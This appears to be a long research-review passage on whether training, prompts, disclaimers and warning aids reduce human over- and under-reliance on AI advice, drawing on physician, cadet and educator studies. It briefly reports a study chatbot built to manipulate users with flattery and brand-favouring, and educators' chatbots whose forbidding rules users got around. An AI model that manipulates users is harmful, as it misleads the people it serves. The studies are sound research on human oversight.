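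The stronger reaction to the AI's performance could be either good learning or overreaction. Suppose a trained person thinks it equally likely that the AI beats them in 80% of cases or in 50%, and so expects it to win 65% of the time. They should lower that estimate to about 59% after seeing it lose once, or raise it to about 68% after seeing it win once. The failure should change their estimate nearly twice as much as the success would, because they expected a success. This is consistent with the results: according to the talk's abstract, people punished failures more than they rewarded successes. But one failure should not have made this person abandon the AI, because they should still expect it to win more often than not.

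Overreaction better explains another result in the abstract, that the effect extended to irrelevant tasks. Gao and colleagues registered a study of this kind, in which people practise either predicting exam scores or estimating celebrities' body mass index from photographs, then receive AI advice on the other task. An AI system's error in predicting an exam score is little evidence of how well it can judge a photograph. A course that trains people in their own job may therefore also need to teach that a single result is weak evidence about the AI, and even weaker evidence about its performance on other tasks.

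### The average effect of attempts to reduce aversion

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations. If half of an untreated group would use an algorithm, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 59%.

This figure does not measure the effect of training. Capogrosso and colleagues divided the interventions into those aimed at the human, the algorithm and the context, but in their abstract they do not report how many were training or give a separate result for training. The largest effect they highlight, 0.55, came from changes to the environment in which people use the algorithm. Their examples of promising approaches are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in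 more objective terms, both of which an employer can do without teaching anyone to judge advice.

The average also measures aversion, not the quality of decisions. Telling staff that thousands of people like an algorithm would probably make them use it more, whether or not it was good.

### When greater use improves decisions

Greater use of an algorithm helps only if the algorithm deserves more weight than people were giving it. For numerical advice, there is a simple formula for the best weight when the person's errors and the algorithm's are unrelated and neither tends to be too high or too low:

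best weight of advice = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (algorithm's typical error)²]

The table applies this to an invented lesson that persuades people to raise the weight they give to advice from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Invented example | Person's error | Algorithm's error | Best weight | Final error at weight 0.3 | Final error at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good algorithm | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
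| Poor algorithm | 4 | 8 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

With the good algorithm, the lesson cuts people's errors by about 30%. With the poor one, it increases them by more than a third.

Most experiments on algorithm aversion avoid this problem by using an algorithm that is better than the participants, so greater use is an improvement on average, as it would have been for everyone in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. But such an experiment cannot show whether a lesson would also make people accept a worse algorithm, or whether they would accept the good algorithm's worst forecasts, particularly when they make one choice for all its forecasts. Reich and colleagues' main outcomes were trust and choice, and Berger, Adam and colleagues measured how far people relied on an adviser. Dzieżyk and colleagues went further and measured the accuracy of people's estimates. A later registration by Gao, Wang and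 Wang (2022), *Expertise, Personal Experience, and Algorithm Aversion (new study 1)*, lists among its outcomes the distance between the weight people give advice and the best weight, which would distinguish the two rows of the table.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI recommendations, some of which came with explanations. The explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. The students saw the explanations during the task rather than in training beforehand, but a course that makes an algorithm more persuasive could have the same effect.

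On these figures, the explanations would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than about 52% of cases. If it was right in 90%, accuracy would rise by about 3.4 percentage points. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade-off unless the AI's rare errors were far more dangerous than the mistakes it prevented.

A direct test of a course would have people use two algorithms after the training, one that performs better than they do and one that performs worse, with enough evidence to tell which is which. It would then measure whether the training leads them to use the better algorithm more without also using the worse one more.

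## Training compared with prompts and checks during the task

Employers can also change what people see while they decide. When Lai and colleagues interviewed people who had just studied guidelines for spotting fake hotel reviews, some said there were too many to remember and asked to see them on the screen. Where an employer can provide such an aid, training is worth its cost only if it improves decisions more than the aid alone does or still helps when the aid is missing.

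### A traffic light beside each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an aid against automation bias with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The study followed up the same group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

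Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a percentage rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the rating was the average confidence of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

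Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with the aid scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so it does not measure how much over-reliance or under-reliance changed.

The lights gave physicians new information about each case, so a physician could have scored higher by distrusting every recommendation with a red light, without checking any more carefully than before. The trial therefore shows that the aid helped, but not that it changed the physicians' habits. It also doesn't compare the aid with training, because every participant had already received at least ten hours of instruction in using ChatGPT or a similar model, including practice in evaluating its answers. The result does suggest that this instruction had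 left room for improvement.

The lights may work less well on ChatGPT's own errors than on errors planted by researchers. A model that can diagnose a case correctly can detect a planted error. But when GPT-5.1 gets a case wrong, it may rate its own answer highly, and the other models may make the same mistake. The green light would then be a new source of automation bias for physicians who had learned to trust it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a monitoring system generally helped people judge what was true, but could steer them away from accurate content when it made mistakes.

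### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision so that the person thinks. It gives no new information about whether the advice is right, so it is a closer alternative to training in careful checking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 online participants. The participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. Some had to decide before they saw a simulated AI's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

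The system was correct about three quarters of the time. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate from the published averages.

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
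| Right answers when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but did not measurably raise overall accuracy. If the estimates in the last row are right, discrimination (*d′*) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and the criterion (*c*) from about −0.5 to −0.2, so people became better at telling right advice from wrong and less inclined to accept advice overall. With a system that was wrong 5% of the time, the same rates would give about 69% right answers when the advice appeared immediately and 65% with cognitive forcing. However, the fall in right answers when the AI was right could be due to chance.

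The three versions did not differ measurably. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy thinking hard. This holds for the complete task, which included finding the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by nearly the same amount at picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy thinking hard and from 9% to 26% for the others.

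Cognitive forcing does not always work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 participants in which three versions of it did not reduce how much biased AI recommendations influenced judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It may work better when used selectively. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing users to pause when their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. Showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not reduce under-reliance.

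Buçinca and colleagues also cite medical research in which cognitive forcing improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about errors of judgment. This favours aids used during the task, but it does not show what happens after they are removed. In Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues' *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), 34 people wrote answers to workplace questions with AI help. Those who sometimes had to draft their own answer first used more of the AI's text when no draft was required. The researchers suggest that people were compensating for their earlier effort. If so, a forced step may not teach a habit that lasts after the step is removed.

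### Disclaimers

A disclaimer demands less effort from the user than cognitive forcing does. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 online participants to answer two logic questions from an American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice at the end of every piece of it. Another saw colours marking the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A third saw the model's reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer from it.

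The table covers logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Aid | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Recommended answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The disclaimer was the only aid that reduced both errors without making people much more suspicious in general. But the evidence is weak because it rests on two questions, the improvement in the ratio of right to wrong advice adopted was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues tested three aids on several measures. Participants' final accuracy did not differ measurably between groups.

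On the jars, the disclaimer seems only to have made people more cautious. If moving more than halfway to the AI's estimate counts as following it, people followed helpful advice 74% of the time with the disclaimer and 80% without it. For unhelpful advice, the figures were 53% and 61%. Discrimination was almost the same with and without the disclaimer, at 0.57 and 0.56. One possible reason is that people told to verify an answer can reread a logical argument, but they can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar.

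Disclaimers may also lose their effect with repetition. Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a message that appears every time, but each of their participants saw the disclaimer only four times. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which changing a warning's appearance slowed this loss of attention but did not stop it.

### Making people answer for their decisions

Accountability means that people expect to explain or justify their decisions to someone. It can apply throughout the job and, like cognitive forcing, gives no information about individual cases. In an experiment with 181 participants, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites this experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance. The researchers studied omission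 and commission errors, neither of which includes rejecting correct advice.

Employers may find it hard to make professionals feel more accountable than they already do. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in a simulated flight, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The notice about legal responsibility in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment did not significantly change behaviour either.

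### Experiments that combined training with an aid

Skitka's experiment with 96 simulated crews tested both training and a prompt during the task. Each crew received one of three briefings, and half the crews also saw the word "Verify" added to every directive from the automated aid. The briefings affected commission errors, but the prompt had no measurable effect on omission or commission errors.

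This is the best evidence that training can do better than a prompt, but the prompt was weak. It appeared beside both right and wrong directives and did not make anyone stop. The experiment also had an 80% chance of detecting the prompt's effect only if the prompt prevented at least about one of the six possible commission errors. For the same chance of detecting that the prompt changed the benefit of a briefing, the change would have had to be about 2.6 errors.

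Mozannar and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in their experiments on traffic lights and exam questions. They tested both the lessons on where an AI system was strong and weak and an aid that displayed the same rules during the task. For instance, when a photograph belonged to a group where the AI did badly, the screen described the group and recommended ignoring the AI.

| Accuracy with the AI | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
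|---|---|---|
| No lessons or recommendations | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Lessons only | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic lights, lessons alone and recommendations alone worked about equally well, although only the gain from lessons was significant. People with lessons took 5.9 seconds per photograph, compared with 8.7 seconds for people with recommendations. If the two gains had added up, people with both would have scored about 87%, seven points more than they did.

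One explanation is that recommendations added little to the rules people had just learned and discouraged them from using their own judgment. Trained people pressed the "use AI" button for 66.5% of photographs when they saw recommendations and 25.5% when they did not. Their accuracy with recommendations was close to the AI's 79.0%. But untrained people who saw recommendations pressed the button for only 21.4% of photographs, so the recommendations alone can't explain the increase.

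On the exam questions, recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy by about five points and added six seconds per question. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it is a reason to test an aid before installing it.

These experiments do not cleanly separate the effect of training from that of the aid. Trained participants worked both with and without the aid's recommendations, in random order, so some took the unaided test just after using the aid.

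Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a briefing before the task with warnings during it, but no group received both. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring particular brands. Some learned about these tactics beforehand, and others received a warning when a separate program detected one. Within each group, some also had to respond to a prompt before continuing.

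People without help followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%, the only significant reduction. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from the figure for no help or for warnings alone. The briefings did not significantly reduce compliance, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Like Qazi and colleagues' traffic lights, the warnings had the advantage of identifying the particular answers to doubt. The main outcome counted only manipulative recommendations, so it does not show whether warned people also rejected good ones.

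### The trial that researchers still need to run

None of these experiments combined training with an aid, measured both over-reliance and under-reliance, and tested people again later without the aid. A two-by-two trial could do all three. Researchers would randomly assign people to real or placebo training, and within each group to work with or without the aid. Everyone would then judge a mixture of right and wrong advice and, some weeks later, judge new cases without the aid.

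An invented set of results shows why the later test matters.

| Invented example | Wrong advice accepted, first test | Right advice accepted, first test | Wrong advice accepted, later test | Right advice accepted, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Training only | 45% | 88% | 48% | 89% |
| Aid only | 30% | 88% | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 28% | 87% | 50% | 89% |

In the first test, training reduces over-reliance by 15 points among people without the aid but by only 2 points among people with it. An employer who can always provide the aid would have little reason to pay for the training. In the later test, people who had only the aid do worse than people who had neither the aid nor the training, because they have learned to wait for a warning. Training prevents most of this harm, so it would help staff who move between systems or whose aid might fail.

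The aid should make some mistakes in the first test, such as showing a green light beside wrong advice. Otherwise the trial would compare imperfect people with a perfect aid. Researchers should also separately test aids that identify suspicious cases and prompts that only make people stop and think, since the two may lead to different habits.

Such a trial would need many participants. If about 84 people are enough to detect that training reduces over-reliance by 30 points, about four times as many are needed to detect that the aid changes that reduction by 30 points. An employer who has already chosen an aid could run a smaller trial that gives everyone the aid and half of them the training.

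## Evidence from trained professionals, and whether effects last

People who judge whether AI training works for professionals usually don't compare those professionals with similar people who had no training. Professionals who have taken a course on AI still follow its wrong advice, and some people infer from this that such courses fail. For example, a writer for the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx concludes from a single trial that formal AI literacy training "doesn't prevent automation bias" and that hospitals need better system design instead. Others infer that training works because trained professionals did well.

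### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

The newsletter's evidence is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, optionally consulting GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

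| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The argument that the course failed has three premises:

1. The physicians had learned to evaluate ChatGPT's output critically.
2. Errors in the output still lowered their scores by 14 points.
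3. Physicians who had not taken the course would have lost no more than that.

The trial supports the first two premises but not the third, because every participant had taken the course. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost seven, it doubled the loss, perhaps by making physicians too confident in the tool. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities. It does show that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of teaching, so a hospital should not treat a course certificate as a safeguard.

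Even the 14 points are hard to interpret, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. Suppose a physician gets 60% of cases right alone and 90% with correct advice, and rejects every wrong recommendation. This physician would average 90% with six correct recommendations and 75% with three correct and three wrong ones. The 15-point drop comes entirely from having correct advice on fewer cases. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the loss came from being misled.

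Counting how often people's answers match the wrong advice doesn't solve the problem either, because people and machines can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI system produced suggestions throughout, but the physicians saw them in only some of the consultations. When the system was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they saw its suggestion (57%) and in 19 of the 47 where they didn't (40%).

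The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −3 to 37). An evaluator who looked only at the assisted consultations would have reported 57% over-reliance, even though most of those errors might have happened without assistance. This problem is probably smaller with planted errors, because researchers can choose mistakes that a physician would rarely make alone.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that wrong information misleads people whoever supplies it. A physician might have accepted the same planted error from a senior colleague or a textbook. If so, the trial measured ordinary trust in a knowledgeable source, not anything specific to automation. The errors would be just as harmful to patients, but to prevent them, physicians would need lessons on how language models work less than practice in testing any proposed diagnosis, including their own.

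### Trained physicians who did well

The same group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, could be misread in the opposite way. Sixty licensed physicians took a course on AI and were then randomly assigned to have access to either conventional resources alone or GPT-4o as well. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% CI 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same amount of time.

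In a news item about the trial, LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led it, describes training in critical evaluation as "essential" for safe use. The Madrid researchers also suggest, citing other trials, that physicians may gain more from language models when they have had AI literacy training. But the Lahore researchers randomised access to GPT-4o, not the training. In the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, Akhtar et al. (2025) planned at least ten hours of training for every participant. The result shows that trained physicians do much better with GPT-4o than without it, but untrained physicians might have gained just as much.

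Another trial cannot reliably supply the missing comparison. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians did not have to take a course on the model first, and access to GPT-4 raised their scores by only 2 percentage points (95% CI −4 to 8), from a median of 74% to 76%. Subtracting 2 from 27.5 would give an estimated gain of about 25 points from the course.

The subtraction isn't valid, because the trials differed in much more than training. The physicians without GPT-4 already scored 74%, so they could not have gained 27.5 points even with perfect answers. The physicians in Pakistan started from 43% and used a newer model. The trials may also have differed in their cases, the available resources and the physicians' earlier education. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

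GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it (95% CI 5.5 to 17.5). On average, the physicians would have scored better by copying its answers. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. The lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, attributes this to warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed. The physicians would therefore have done best by accepting more of the model's advice while still overruling it in those cases.

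Together, the two trials suggest that similar courses left physicians with both problems. They did worse when the advice was wrong and did not get the full benefit when it was good. Neither trial can show whether its course had reduced one problem at the expense of the other.

### West Point cadets and the public

Comparing trained and untrained people helps only if the two groups are otherwise similar. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. All cadets receive military training and some teaching about AI. The public group was drawn from a larger international survey and included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

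Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Recommendations were right or wrong at random. The results below are from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

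| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Countries | United States | Nine countries |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Studied science, technology, engineering or maths | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
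| Counted as rejecting right advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, though they acknowledge they can't prove it.

Selection could also explain the difference. West Point admits cadets partly for their grades and qualities such as discipline, and cadets expect to make decisions of this kind in their careers. They may have resisted wrong advice just as well when they arrived. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, so many of them may not have understood the task or tried hard. People who can't identify an aircraft have little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. Cadets also received a small amount of course credit for taking part, and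 fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex, but they could not adjust for motivation or for what the academy looks for in applicants. They also could not separate the effect of the group from the effect of the survey year, since all the public answered in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that the gap in time should not matter because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. However, people's readiness to follow an AI system may have changed while chatbots became an everyday tool.

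Cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, but in the adjusted analysis that index did not predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against AI education as the explanation, because if knowing about AI protected the cadets, people who scored higher should have made fewer errors. The result is not decisive, because the index is crude and has only two factual questions.

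The figures of about 45% probably greatly exaggerate how much more often both groups rejected right advice than followed wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say they counted only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals don't fit this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, about 519 rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis includes 516, but only about half of the 519 should have involved a disagreement, since the advice was right half of the time at random.

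The analysis therefore seems to include cadets who had no reason to switch because their answer was already right and the advice agreed with it. About 258 of the 516 rounds would have had correct advice, and the researchers count 229 of those as algorithm aversion. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, they already agreed with the advice in about 200 of the 258. The data do not establish that cadets were as averse to good advice as the public, or that their training had left this aversion unchanged.

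The experiment gives some support to the objection that bad information misleads people whatever its source. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI system (6.5%) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1%). For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. These rates combine right and wrong advice, so they are only indirect evidence about errors.

Cadets switched more often when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when told testing was still under way (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested system would be useful in a real command post, where such a system is more likely to be right. It could not help in the experiment, because the advisers were equally accurate regardless of how they were described.

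### Professional experience as a kind of training

Long experience in a job may protect people against automation bias more than a course on AI does. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

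| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others and did no worse with right ones. They seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of suggestions in general. This makes sense, because someone who can read a mammogram well can compare the suggestion with their own reading. It also fits the experiments on warnings and AI literacy, which worked best when people could recognise the right answer.

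Still, the experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The run of correct suggestions at the start, the opposite of failure exposure, may have lowered their accuracy. Experience was also not randomly assigned, and radiologists who stay in the job for decades may have been better at it from the beginning. With only 27 people split into three groups, the estimates are rough.

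### Whether debiasing lasts and carries over to real decisions

The best evidence that a short course can have lasting effects comes from training against other biases. In 2015, the psychologist Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which people played a computer game or watched a video about common errors of judgment, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Both methods reduced the biases immediately, and at least two months later the reductions were still roughly a fifth or more. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, had larger effects than the videos.

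People in such experiments know that they are being tested on bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave 290 graduate students in three professional programmes a single training session against confirmation bias. The students also solved a business case as part of their studies, without knowing that it was related to the training. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers went ahead despite engineers' concerns about the cold.

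Because their schedules differed, some students took the training before the case and others after it. Those who trained first were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution, the one that confirmed the hypothesis the case suggested. Their written explanations indicate that they had looked less for confirming evidence. Students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups might have differed in some other way. But everybody eventually took the same course, which avoids the main weakness of comparing cadets with the public.

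The skill seems relevant to automated advice because a chatbot's diagnosis is a hypothesis, and a physician who looks only for supporting symptoms will usually find some. Someone trained to ask what would disprove a hypothesis might notice the contradicting reading that several AutoCAMS participants opened but failed to take in.

But the evidence is indirect, because the students in the business case received no advice from a machine. They did not have to judge how reliable an adviser was or resist the convenience of accepting its answer. They also made only one decision, rather than hundreds of routine ones in which the advice was nearly always right. Because the case had a single better solution, it could not show whether the students had become better at judging hypotheses or just more willing to reject the obvious one.

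Experiments on reliance itself have used much shorter delays. The French pupils took their test two days after their workshop, and the 45 people who trained on a failing process-control system took theirs a week after training. Effects that last a week may still disappear over months of work with a reliable system, because each unchecked answer that turns out to be right rewards the user for not checking.

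### What educators did after a course on AI

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 university educators into their work for longer. The educators took an online course on AI's capabilities and limits, prompt writing and the evaluation of AI answers, designed to take about four hours a week for nine weeks. For one assignment, they built chatbots for their own teaching, which they could then release to students and colleagues. The researchers analysed 214 chatbots and more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half.

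Educators tried out most of the chatbots but seldom tested them systematically. They repeatedly tested and revised only 14% of them. For 61% of the chatbots they tried, they did all their testing in a single day before release.

The educators also tested mainly for cooperative users. The researchers compared each kind of request that users made of a chatbot with what its builder had already tried. Builders had covered 91% of the ordinary requests but only six of the 23 adversarial ones (26%), such as attempts to get the chatbot to do a student's assignment. This gap mattered when chatbots gave students answers they were supposed to work out for themselves. In 92% of these failures, the chatbot's instructions already forbade it. The educators had foreseen the risk, but most had not tested whether users could get around the rule.

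Whether educators applied what the course taught also seemed to depend on their software. The course taught several parts of a good prompt, and the software provided a template with a place for each. Between 87% and 90% of the chatbots' prompts gave the chatbot a role, a context and a sequence of steps. The course also taught educators to include worked examples and to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but the template had no place for these. Only 31% of prompts contained examples, and 2% asked for such reasoning. The educators may have found these techniques less useful, but the contrast suggests that a template can help people apply what they were taught.

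Xiao and colleagues did not assess the educators before the course and had no untrained group, so they can't tell what the course changed. Untrained educators might have done even less testing. The task also differs from ordinary reliance, since educators were checking a tool for other people rather than deciding whether to take its advice themselves. The study's main contribution is its long record of what educators did at work.

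### Two air-defence organisations

Employees also learn from their organisation's rules and routines, which may reinforce or undo what a training course taught them. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the US Army has used Patriot and the US Navy has used Aegis, two similar air-defence systems. Both track aircraft and missiles, help identify them and can fire without a human command, although a person can intervene.

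The Army encouraged its crews to rely on the Patriot missile system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgment. The system also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved coalition aircraft and killed three people in total. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a human operator approved an attack on a target the system had misidentified, without independently checking the identification.

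The Navy gave people a larger role in its Aegis system, where several sailors take part in identifying a contact and can do so by hand even when the system is running automatically. Yet in July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

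The contrast illustrates how an organisation can push its staff towards one error or the other, but it is weak evidence that training caused either disaster. The two services also differed in staffing, doctrine, missions and enemies. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita chose well-known accidents, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how often crews used each system correctly. The Navy manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it can't show what the crew had learned.

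It is also unclear whether the crew distrusted Aegis. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, whereas *What is Human in Judgment?* describes them as rejecting it. If they misread or misheard the data under stress, lessons in trusting the system would have helped less than practice in reading its displays during a simulated attack. The Patriot crews had different needs, including enough time and authority to question an identification, which a course can't provide if the standing orders are to fire automatically.

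### Testing reliance training at work

An employer who intends to train everyone can still test whether the training works by using a schedule like the one in the business-school study. The employer randomly picks half the people to take the course first, then tests everyone before the other half take it. A hospital, a law firm or West Point could do this without permanently denying anyone the training.

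For the test, the employer would plant wrong recommendations in ordinary work without telling staff, and have somebody ready to stop any harmful decision. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. The employer would also record how often staff reject recommendations that later prove correct.

Measuring how long the effect lasts requires more people. Staff who learn that they missed a planted error have just experienced failure exposure, so testing them again six months later would partly measure the effect of the first test. It is better to test each person once, some after a month and others after six months. Groups of 42 are enough to detect a fall in over-reliance from 70% to 40%, so the four groups needed, trained and untrained at each time, would total about 168 people. The untrained groups would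 have to wait six months for the course, and some may pick up its lessons from colleagues in the meantime, which would make the course look less effective than it is.
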